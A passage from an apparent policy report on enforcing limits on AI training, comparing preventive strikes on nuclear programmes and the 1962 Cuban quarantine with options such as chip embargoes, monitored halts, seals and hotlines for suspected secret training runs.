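| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 (Israel) | A known reactor under inspection; its military purpose was a guess | About 7 months from cabinet approval | Disputed | None at the time |
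| Al-Shifa factory, Sudan, 1998 (United States) | One soil sample and reported links to al-Qaeda | 13 days after the attacks that prompted it | None shown | None by Sudan |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 (Israel) | Photographs from inside the building | About 6 months from the photographs | Apparently permanent | None |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 (attributed to the United States and Israel) | A plant that inspectors visited | Several years | From almost none to two years | Cyberattacks that US officials blamed on Iran |
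| Nuclear sites in Iran, June 2025 (Israel and the United States) | Inspectors' measurements, but no proof of a decision to build a bomb | About 7 months from Israel's order to prepare | Roughly 3 to 9 months | Missiles fired at Israel and a US base |

### Osirak: a delay or a spur?

Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a research reactor supplied by France, to make plutonium for bombs. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* recounts that before attacking, Israel sabotaged equipment for the reactor in 1979, assassinated a leading scientist in 1980 and asked France to end its help. The Israeli cabinet approved an air strike in October 1980, and aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. The Security Council condemned the strike. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

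In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts the conventional view that the strike kept Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. One reason is that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Iraq could have diverted the reactor's uranium fuel or produced plutonium in secret, but Arms Control Wonk (2005), which checked Reiter's sources, found that inspectors could have detected either and that neither would have yielded much bomb material. According to USC Dornsife, France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it saw signs of military use.

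The strike may even have created the programme that Israel feared. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* concludes from Iraqi sources that the strike triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The strike also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but a decade later the country was close to being able to build a bomb.

Much of this evidence comes from Iraqi scientists who published their accounts after the 2003 invasion, when they had reason to describe their earlier work as innocent. A 1981 IAEA analysis supports their account of the reactor's limits. But it can't show what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel hadn't attacked the reactor, and he might have started a secret programme anyway.

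Inspectors had access to Osirak, but they discovered the full extent of the later programme only after Iraq had lost a war. An attack on a declared data centre could similarly push AI work into places inspectors do not know about.

### Al-Shifa: force on thin evidence

Al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, which it said produced an ingredient of the nerve gas VX. The main physical evidence was a soil sample containing EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

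*Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that US officials said they had collected the sample two months before the attack and analysed it a month later. That left them about a month to test the result. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months earlier. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the United States could not request a challenge inspection under it.

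Some of the other claims would have been easy to check. The Independent quotes an official saying that the United States had seen no commercial products from the factory. Yet the factory was the largest medicine factory in Khartoum and employed more than 300 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. The missiles killed one employee and wounded eleven.

A chemist working for the factory's owner later arranged for laboratories to test samples from 13 places at the site, including an intact septic tank that collected the factory's waste. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, reports that the laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product. According to Human Rights Watch, the US government refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the US sample and rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation.

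The New York Review of Books describes later court testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, that partly supported the claim of chemical weapons work in Khartoum. But work somewhere in the city does not show that this factory was involved, so the evidence was too weak to justify an attack that nobody could reverse.

Sudan was too weak to impose serious consequences on the United States for a mistake, and US courts dismissed the owner's claim for compensation. A powerful government that expects so few consequences has little incentive to check its evidence carefully. An attack can also destroy the evidence needed to check afterwards whether it was justified. Bombing a data centre, for example, might destroy the chips and logs that could show what the centre had been computing.

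### Al-Kibar: silence after the strike

In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. They appeared to show a nuclear reactor similar to one in North Korea. US intelligence agencies were confident that the building housed a reactor but much less sure that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. President George W. Bush preferred diplomacy and declined to attack. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had begun to operate.

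The United States released its evidence only in April 2008, and Israel did not publicly admit responsibility for the strike until 2018. Israeli leaders hoped that silence would spare President Bashar al-Assad the humiliation that might force him to retaliate. Syria said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and it did not strike back.

Silence probably helped, though Syria was also militarily weaker than Israel. Assad had his own reason to keep quiet, since he could not complain about losing a reactor without admitting that he had built one. An innocent government would have every reason to publicise the attack, so silence is least likely to work after a false alarm.

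The strike also made the accusation harder to verify. By the time inspectors first visited, in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The IAEA took until May 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board then found Syria in non-compliance, but the Security Council took no action.

### Stuxnet: sabotage without a public attack

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. No one disputed the plant's existence, since inspectors visited it. The Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but had not authorised sabotage.

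Around the beginning of 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, probably because of the Stuxnet worm. Some US officials estimated that sabotage had delayed the programme by up to two years. Sceptics doubt that it had much effect, because Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising.

Stuxnet did not start a war. US prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers over attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013, and US officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. These attacks may have been retaliation for Stuxnet, but Iran could also have been responding to new sanctions and other cyberattacks.

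### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The finding did not authorise force, and Israel had not been waiting for it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. The United States joined the attack nine days after the bombing began.

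Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for ten bombs if enriched further. There was thus strong evidence that Iran could build a bomb, but much weaker evidence that it had decided to. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA said that Iran had stopped developing a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts believed that parts of that work had secretly survived.

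The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports that American analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months before the strikes, and in nine months to a year afterwards. By these estimates, the strikes added three to nine months. The estimates count from when Iran decides to build a bomb, so they do not run out on a fixed date.

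Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, attacked a US air base in Qatar. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed about 30 people in Israel and, by Iran's count, more than 1,000 in Iran.

A much larger war began on 28 February 2026, when US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said one of his aims was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. After two months of fighting, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build one. The American attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets, and much of the uranium was probably too deep underground for US bombs to reach.

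Supporters of the strikes can point to results. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Killing scientists may also have caused delays that the estimates miss. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

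### How an attack can lead to a wider conflict

Retaliation is the most direct route to a wider conflict, and it can involve different weapons or a different place from the original attack. Iran responded to the 2026 war partly by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. At least 19 vessels came under attack in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* of 4 December, and oil prices were more than 30% above their pre-war level. The disruption is also hurting countries that had no part in the decision to attack Iran.

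Force can also deprive the attackers of their best source of information. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026 the agency still could not confirm where the plant was.

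Iran passed a law in late June 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The two sides later agreed to resume inspections (World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*), but inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The agency said in its November report that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material (summarised in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

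An Iranian deputy foreign minister said the IAEA probably wanted to visit to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he believed this, inspectors' findings could help an attacker choose its next targets. The operator of a bombed data centre would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

A target may then rebuild somewhere deeper or better hidden. Iran's underground site at Pickaxe Mountain lies an estimated 80 to 100 metres beneath granite, possibly too deep for the largest American bombs. The June 2025 strikes did not hit it, and international inspectors have never visited it, according to Arab News' *Is Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* Iran began digging there in 2020, so the strikes did not cause the project. But Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction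 in 2026 than in any earlier year.

Nobody outside Iran can be sure what the construction is for. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, could not confirm or refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain, according to NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain*. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes another underground site, possibly a missile base, where construction became visible in December 2025.

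Losing inspectors makes false alarms more likely and more dangerous. Outsiders see more suspicious construction but have fewer ways to confirm that it is harmless, and after an attack they also expect the target to cheat. Given that expectation, a single alarm can be enough to justify a strike, as in the earlier numerical example. A government could then justify a second strike with weaker evidence than the first required.

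Each side may also misread what the other intends. Israel's attack in June 2025 killed military commanders as well as damaging nuclear sites, and eight months later another attack killed Iran's leader. A government told in future that an attack will stop at one facility has reason to doubt it, and if it expects an attempt to overthrow it, it has less reason to hold back. Leaders under attack may also decide that they need the forbidden weapon for protection. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raises this possibility about Iran.

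Inflicting damage does not necessarily produce concessions either. In July 2026, US intelligence judged that military strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

### What would a delay be worth against an AI project?

A delay is useful mainly if something else ends the programme in the meantime, so an attack without a plan for the months that follow may only postpone the same choice. Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed its secret programme to inspectors. The delay from Stuxnet may have helped diplomats reach the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, although sanctions also contributed.

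The attackers destroyed factories in Iran, but the most valuable product of those factories probably survived. An AI developer could protect its work more easily, because it can store a copy of a partly trained model elsewhere. If an attack destroyed the data centre on day 100 of the 146-day run on 100,000 chips from the earlier example, a developer with a copy and a second cluster half the size could finish the remaining 46 days of work in 92 days. The attack would delay the run by only 46 days, plus the time needed to restart. Without a copy, the developer would have to repeat the whole run, which would take 292 days on the smaller cluster, and the delay would be 246 days.

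A single strike would delay a violator that kept spare chips elsewhere much less than the damage to the building suggests. The attacker would also have to find those chips, which might mean attacking more sites and taking a greater risk of war.

### Would any of this work against a nuclear-armed rival?

In all five cases the target was a weaker state without nuclear weapons. Governments have considered attacking the nuclear programmes of stronger countries but have usually held back. American officials studied ways to stop China's first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack on Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal. Neither country attacked. So the list of strikes leaves out the cases in which leaders thought the risk was too great.

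An attack on a nuclear power would not automatically cause a nuclear war. Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable bombers at Russian air bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, and Russia kept most of its nuclear forces. A strike on an AI facility could be more alarming if the facility also supported military command systems, or if its owner saw the strike as the first step of an attack on its nuclear weapons.

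Even a small chance of nuclear war can cancel the benefit of a strike. On the invented scale used earlier, if nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a 5% chance of causing one would cancel the gain from striking a proven violator. A nuclear-armed rival could also respond in many other ways, including cyberattacks on the attacker's data centres.

Covert action may be safer because the target can ignore it without looking weak. Stuxnet and Al-Kibar give some support to this, since neither led to open war at the time. But open force later followed covert action in both Iraq and Iran. Sabotage and assassination did not remove the pressure for a strike on Osirak, and Israel and the United States bombed Natanz 15 years after Stuxnet was discovered. The sabotage did not necessarily cause these later attacks, and it may have delayed them.

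Secrecy also makes sabotage a poor way to enforce a treaty. If the owner of a training run thinks its computers failed by accident, neither it nor other governments will learn that cheating is punished. A saboteur that reveals itself can explain what the owner must do to end the attacks, but it loses the secrecy that made retaliation less likely. Once sabotage is known, governments are also more likely to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, so two AI powers that were sabotaging each other could escalate over an accident.

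## What did the Cuban quarantine achieve before its deadline?

In October 1962 President Kennedy had to decide whether to bomb Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba before they were ready to fire. The Soviet Union could retaliate with its other nuclear weapons. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which his government called a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war, and kept an air strike in reserve. More missiles became ready while the quarantine was in force, and the Soviet Union then agreed to remove them all.

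The missiles broke no arms control treaty, but the Soviet government had publicly described its shipments to Cuba as defensive. Kennedy faced a hidden weapons programme and a false denial, and he had little time to respond.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Analysts recognised them the next evening and told the White House on the morning of 16 October, according to the CIA's *Part II Crisis October 16-28 1962*. Kennedy's advisers debated in secret for almost a week before he announced the discovery on television on 22 October. The quarantine took effect on 24 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. The first measure therefore came nine days after analysts recognised the sites, and the settlement came after thirteen. The response was much faster than those in the treaty disputes described earlier,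 but still too slow to stop a three-day training run.

The Americans had so little time partly because they found the missiles late. Work on the sites had probably begun in early September. A CIA official told Kennedy that no U-2 had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). The reasons were bad weather and a wish to avoid provoking new Soviet air defences.

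### When would the missiles be ready?

At the first White House meeting on 16 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed that any air strike come before the missile sites were operational, because after that crews might fire some missiles before American aircraft could destroy them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was less sure that this was the critical point, because firing even one missile would mean general nuclear war, a war Soviet leaders would have to choose. McNamara replied that nobody in Washington knew how firmly Moscow controlled the warheads (JFK Library, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, 1962).

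The table shows how the estimates changed. The first row comes from that evening's meeting, transcribed in the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962). The other rows come from a series of intelligence reports beginning with the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962). The medium-range missiles could fly about 1,900 kilometres and the intermediate-range ones about 4,100.

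| Date of estimate | Medium-range missiles | Intermediate-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | All ready within two weeks, one perhaps much sooner | Sites not yet found |
| 18 October | 16 ready now, perhaps 32 within a week | Ready in December |
| 19 October | Two sites ready now, two more within a week | First site ready within six weeks, second in late December |
| 20 October | Four sites could fire some missiles in an emergency; all four fully ready by 1 November | Ready between 1 and 15 December |
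| 24 October | Two sites slip from 22 to 25 October | No change |
| 26 October | One of those sites slips another day, probably because of rain | No change |
| 27 October | Five of six sites fully ready, the sixth due the next day | No change |
| 28 October | All 24 launchers fully ready | Construction continues, but no missiles seen |

On 16 October McNamara's deadline seemed to be up to two weeks away. Two days later it seemed to have already passed for 16 missiles, mainly because analysts had learned more about the sites.

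The deadline also depended on what "operational" meant. The State Department's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) distinguishes an emergency capability, in which a site could fire some missiles if ordered, from a full capability, in which it could fire its whole first load within six to eight hours. The department's *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) reports that the launchers and missiles at one site were still bunched together in a field on 18 October. Analysts concluded that the Soviet crews were preparing for full readiness and that immediate firing was not their main objective.

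By the time Kennedy chose a quarantine, it was too late to act before the first missiles were ready to fire. But there was still time to keep out the intermediate-range missiles, and perhaps to get the others removed before they became a permanent threat.

### Four options

The advisers considered protest, quarantine, air strike and invasion. The table summarises their main arguments.

| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against |
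|---|---|---|
| Protest and negotiation | Time to consult allies and warn Khrushchev; no immediate violence | Work would continue, and a later strike would become more dangerous |
| Quarantine | No more missiles would arrive; less trouble with allies; less risk of general war | Slow; left the existing missiles in place; might look weak |
| Air strike | Could destroy most known missiles quickly | Some would survive; thousands of Soviet deaths; probable retaliation |
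| Invasion | Could remove the missiles and Fidel Castro's government | A long, costly involvement in Cuba and a high risk of a wider war |

The case for a sudden strike was diplomatic as well as military. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon argued on 16 October that a public warning might force Soviet leaders to promise retaliation. He thought they might be able to back down if the United States attacked quickly and announced that it would go no further.

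General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the United States would lose its last chance to destroy the missiles if it waited, because Soviet crews would camouflage them. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to Kennedy, disagreed, saying that the build-up would end if Soviet ships did not force their way through. Taylor was right about the camouflage, which analysts described as increasingly effective by 28 October.

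Kennedy combined the two approaches. On 20 October he said he was ready to start the blockade and to prepare an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday. He expected to learn within a day or two whether the Soviet crews had stopped work. The crews kept working, but he did not order the strike.

### Could an air strike destroy every missile?

Taylor told Kennedy on the first evening, "We'll never get it all, Mr. President." On 20 October McNamara estimated that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles.

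The next morning, Kennedy questioned Taylor and General Walter Sweeney, the head of the Tactical Air Command. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Taylor said they could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. American analysts had located about 30 missiles but assumed about 48 were on the island. Destroying 27 of the known missiles would therefore leave about 21 in total, though many of these might have had no launcher ready. The CIA estimated that only 8 to 12 missiles were operational that day.

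John McCone, the director of the CIA, joined the same meeting partway through and recorded something different. In McCone (1962), *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, McNamara and Taylor cannot promise to destroy all the missiles but give "a 90 per cent probability". This could mean a 90% chance of destroying them all, a far more optimistic claim. If each of 30 missiles had an independent 90% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 30 would be only about 4%. A president who misunderstood the figure could have badly underestimated the danger of a strike.

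A missile that survived the first wave of aircraft could be fired before the second arrived if its crew had already finished the earlier preparations. The final countdown took 20 to 40 minutes, and crews would have about 10 minutes' warning of the first wave but 40 minutes' warning of the second.

Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all thought the first strike would require more strikes on later days and eventually an invasion, so the supposedly limited option was likely to lead to the most severe one. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, also objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor.

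### What the quarantine stopped

The quarantine almost certainly kept more missiles out of Cuba. By the night of 24 October, three Soviet ships that might have been carrying missiles were reportedly changing course, according to the CIA's *Supplement 5 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962). Two days later they were heading back towards the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Supplement 6 to Joint Evaluation* (1962). Analysts had expected 40 launchers, but only the 24 medium-range ones became ready. Analysts never saw an intermediate-range missile in Cuba, according to the State Department's *Supplement 9 to Joint Evaluation* (1962).

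The quarantine also showed resolve without forcing an immediate fight. The US Navy let the tanker *Bucharest* through because it carried only oil, which was not on the banned list (JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962)). Rusk had wanted to leave oil off the list to make clear that the United States wanted the missiles gone and was not trying to overthrow Castro. Kennedy could add oil later if he needed more pressure. Khrushchev could turn his ships around without losing any, and he had several days to look for a settlement.

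But the quarantine did not stop work at the missile sites. Photographs from 25 October showed rapid construction and no sign that crews planned to dismantle anything, according to the State Department's *Supplement 7 to Joint Evaluation* (1962). Work continued at every missile site photographed on 27 October.

The quarantine did not keep nuclear warheads out of Cuba either. They had begun to arrive on 4 October, ten days before the photographs, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), and US intelligence never detected them while they were there. Under Secretary of State George Ball had hoped that none had arrived yet, in which case a blockade could leave the missiles useless. Taylor doubted that the United States could block air deliveries, and CIA analysts later calculated that one Soviet Tu-114 aircraft could carry up to ten warheads to Cuba without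 stopping.

### Why did Khrushchev agree?

On 26 October Khrushchev privately suggested that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, according to the annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey.

President Kennedy sent a formal reply that accepted the terms of the first letter. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Robert Kennedy said that the United States would bomb the bases if it had to, and that a war could then kill millions. He asked for an answer the next day but insisted that this was a request and not an ultimatum.

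Robert Kennedy also offered to end the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy replied that they could be gone in four to five months if the agreement stayed secret. A public trade would have damaged NATO, which had formally approved the missiles.

Khrushchev accepted by radio on 28 October. Dobrynin received his instructions an hour and a half later because a telegraph station had delayed them, as he explained to Robert Kennedy (Dobrynin 1962). The United States quietly removed its missiles from Turkey the following spring, according to Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

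Khrushchev received the threat and both concessions almost together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. His first letter suggests that the promise not to invade might have been enough. But the quarantine alone had not persuaded him to stop work or remove anything. McNamara had predicted on 20 October that the Soviet Union would remove its missiles only if the United States offered something in return, and he had named withdrawing the missiles in Turkey and Italy as a likely concession.

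Fear of an American attack probably did much to make Khrushchev give way, and someone who favours force could point to that. But the quarantine made the threat more believable by giving American forces time to prepare, and it gave both leaders time to find terms they could accept.

### What nearly went wrong

The slower course carried its own risks, and several arose on 27 October. A Soviet air defence missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Soviet officers on the island had fired without approval from Moscow. American analysts were not sure at first what had happened, and the State Department's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) lists a lack of oxygen in the cockpit as a less likely explanation. The president did not retaliate, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that if American aircraft began returning fire, they might start a chain reaction that would be very hard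 to stop.

On the same day, another U-2 got lost on a flight to collect air samples near the North Pole and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters took off to bring it home. The flight had nothing to do with Cuba, but Soviet commanders could have mistaken it for reconnaissance before a nuclear attack.

American ships were also hunting Soviet submarines, and their crews did not know that four of the submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo. The ships dropped practice depth charges to signal the submarines to surface. On the evening of 27 October the submarine B-59 had to come up to recharge its batteries. Ships and aircraft surrounded it with searchlights, and aircraft fired past it.

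Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed Savitsky. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, realised that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

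It is uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing. Arkhipov's account, published by the National Security Archive, describes the confusion but does not mention his role or an order to prepare a nuclear weapon. He presents the emergency dive only as something the captain could have done. Ketov and the other witnesses who described an order to prepare the weapon were not on the conning tower. But Arkhipov wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence is weak evidence against their accounts.

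Such risks add up over time. If each day of a naval confrontation had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war (an invented figure), the risk would be about 4% over four days and about 45% over two months. A blockade that was tolerable for four days could therefore be reckless if it continued for months.

The faster course was also more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers knew. McNamara had estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were about 42,000. Analysts had spotted short-range Luna rockets on 25 October, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, US policymakers learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for them had already been in Cuba. If an air strike had led to an invasion, as the generals expected, American troops might have faced nuclear weapons on the beaches.

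### Would a quarantine work on AI chips?

Blocking deliveries of AI chips would resemble the quarantine, and could slow a violator that was still building up its computing power. Suppose a government plans the 146-day run described earlier, on 100,000 H100s, but has installed only 60,000 when other states cut off its supply. The run would then take about 243 days, giving the other states an extra 97 days to negotiate or act. If all 100,000 chips were already installed, the blockade would not delay the run.

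Ships would be a poor way to enforce a blockade on AI chips. The medium-range missiles sent to Cuba needed vessels with unusually long cargo hatches, which made the likely carriers easy to identify. Chips are more like the warheads, because they can arrive by air in ordinary cargo. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could stop many deliveries at the factory, without a naval confrontation.

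An AI quarantine would not stop chips already installed, just as Kennedy's did not remove the missiles already in Cuba. To stop those chips, the other states would have to get the owner to accept a monitored halt, or use sabotage or force. They would therefore need to pair the quarantine with a further demand and an offer in return, as Kennedy did.

The comparison is weakest once the deadline has passed. Missiles that were ready to fire still did no physical damage unless someone ordered a launch, and Soviet crews could take them apart and ship them home. A trained AI model could exist in many hidden copies, so a promise to delete it would be hard to check. Threats of retaliation might still deter a government from misusing the model, as they did with the missiles, but they would not work if nobody controlled the model.

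Kennedy also had unusually good information about whether the quarantine was working. Aerial photographs showed construction continuing and could later show crews removing missiles. He told his advisers that he had been able to act only once he had evidence that would convince allies. Photographs of a data centre would be much less informative.

A single success can't show that a quarantine is usually the right choice. The outcome depended on a leader who was willing to retreat, a concession that the United States could accept, and people such as Arkhipov who stayed calm. Even those who took part could not judge the danger accurately. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), McNamara called the crisis the "most expertly handled" of his time in office, but he did not yet know about the warheads for the Luna rockets.

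Cutting off supplies can also hasten the action it is meant to prevent. In 1941 the United States stopped oil exports to Japan, which wanted to continue its war in China. Japan's leaders saw their reserves shrinking and decided to attack while they still had fuel. A government that expected no more AI chips might start its largest possible training run at once, before its rivals could do anything about the chips it already had.

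## What reversible measures can be taken while the evidence is checked?

Kennedy's quarantine kept new missiles out of Cuba but left Soviet crews free to finish the sites already there. A government that suspects a secret training run would want to stop the run itself while it checks the evidence. An interim measure should stop or slow the suspected activity without punishing anyone or implying guilt, and it should be easy to undo.

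An air strike fails the second test because it is irreversible, and sanctions fail the third because they treat the accused as guilty. A monitored halt, in which the owner stops the chips and inspectors confirm that they are idle, can pass all three. It therefore requires much weaker evidence than a strike, as the earlier threshold calculation showed.

### How much time does a halt add?

A stopped run gets no closer to finishing, so a halt adds to the time left. If a measure removes a share s of the run's speed for h days, the deadline moves back by s × h days. Enforcement then succeeds if

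detection + confirmation + decision + effect < time left + (s × h).

In the earlier example of a 146-day run, detection took 60 days, confirmation 30 and the decision 14, which left 42 days for a response to work. Suppose the owner halts the run from day 65 until the decision on day 104. The run would then finish 39 days later, leaving 81 days for a response instead of 42. Stopping only half the chips over the same period would add about 20 days.

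A halt has to start before the run ends, and it gains investigators less time if AI research continues in the meantime. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, those 81 days of remaining work would shrink to about 47 during a six-month halt, assuming the developer can use the improvements partway through a run. Investigators should finish their checks during the halt, because they may have less time if the run resumes.

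The table lists the main measures from least to most intrusive. The times are rough estimates, except those for chemical inspections and the export rule.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent consultation | Hours | Very low | Partly |
| Preserving logs and hardware | Hours | Storage, some risk to secrets | Yes, if the owner cooperates |
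| Inspectors or seals | Hours if inspectors are already there; up to 5 days after notice under chemical weapons rules | Exposure of commercial or military secrets | Yes |
| Halt of one cluster | Hours once the owner agrees | Idle chips and interrupted services | Yes, if the owner cooperates |
| Mutual halt | Days or weeks, unless agreed in advance | The same, on both sides | Yes, but untested |
| Suspending chip deliveries | 3 days for a recent US export rule | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Yes |
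| Disabling chips remotely | Minutes to weeks, depending on the design | Idle chips, plus the risk of hacking | Not in a secure form |

### Calls, records and inspectors

The first three measures do not stop a run by themselves, so they fail the first test. They can still help arrange a halt or make it more informative.

A hotline lets one government ask another about a suspicious site before acting. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 and 26 September 2026, in almost identical statements quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, one proposed use was to warn the other side when an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack.

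The channel was still mostly a plan in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way to report serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

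Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and probably hire technical staff to do it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Even a well-run channel would not stop a cheat from lying, and using it to discuss treaty violations would require a wider agreement than the one announced.

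Preserving records makes lying harder. The other side could ask the owner of a suspected site to keep its job schedules, power readings and saved models, and to leave the chips where they are. The owner could also hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but inspectors can use it later to check that they have received the original files. It can't expose records forged before it was made, so the request has to come early.

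Inspectors can add seals, which are tags that show whether something has been opened. At a data centre, they might seal the main power switches after a shutdown. The owner could still break a seal, but a broken seal would be a much clearer warning than a satellite image of a busy building.

The MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to monitored chips, so they could act within hours at those sites. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting devices to the cables between existing chips to check what the chips are doing. They think a determined state could get around such devices until researchers have improved them, whereas interviews and whistleblower schemes need little new technology.

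### Halting one cluster or both sides' clusters

The owner can halt a run by saving the model and stopping the work, then let inspectors confirm that the chips are idle. Checking that chips are idle is much easier than finding out what a busy data centre is computing, because an idle one uses far less power and gives off far less heat. A government accused of having an undeclared site could cut the power there without first admitting what the building contains.

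Pausing a training run would lose an innocent owner little work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. But a cheat could continue from a saved copy on other chips, just as it could after an air strike, so a halt at one site is convincing evidence that training has stopped only if inspectors can also watch the country's other large clusters.

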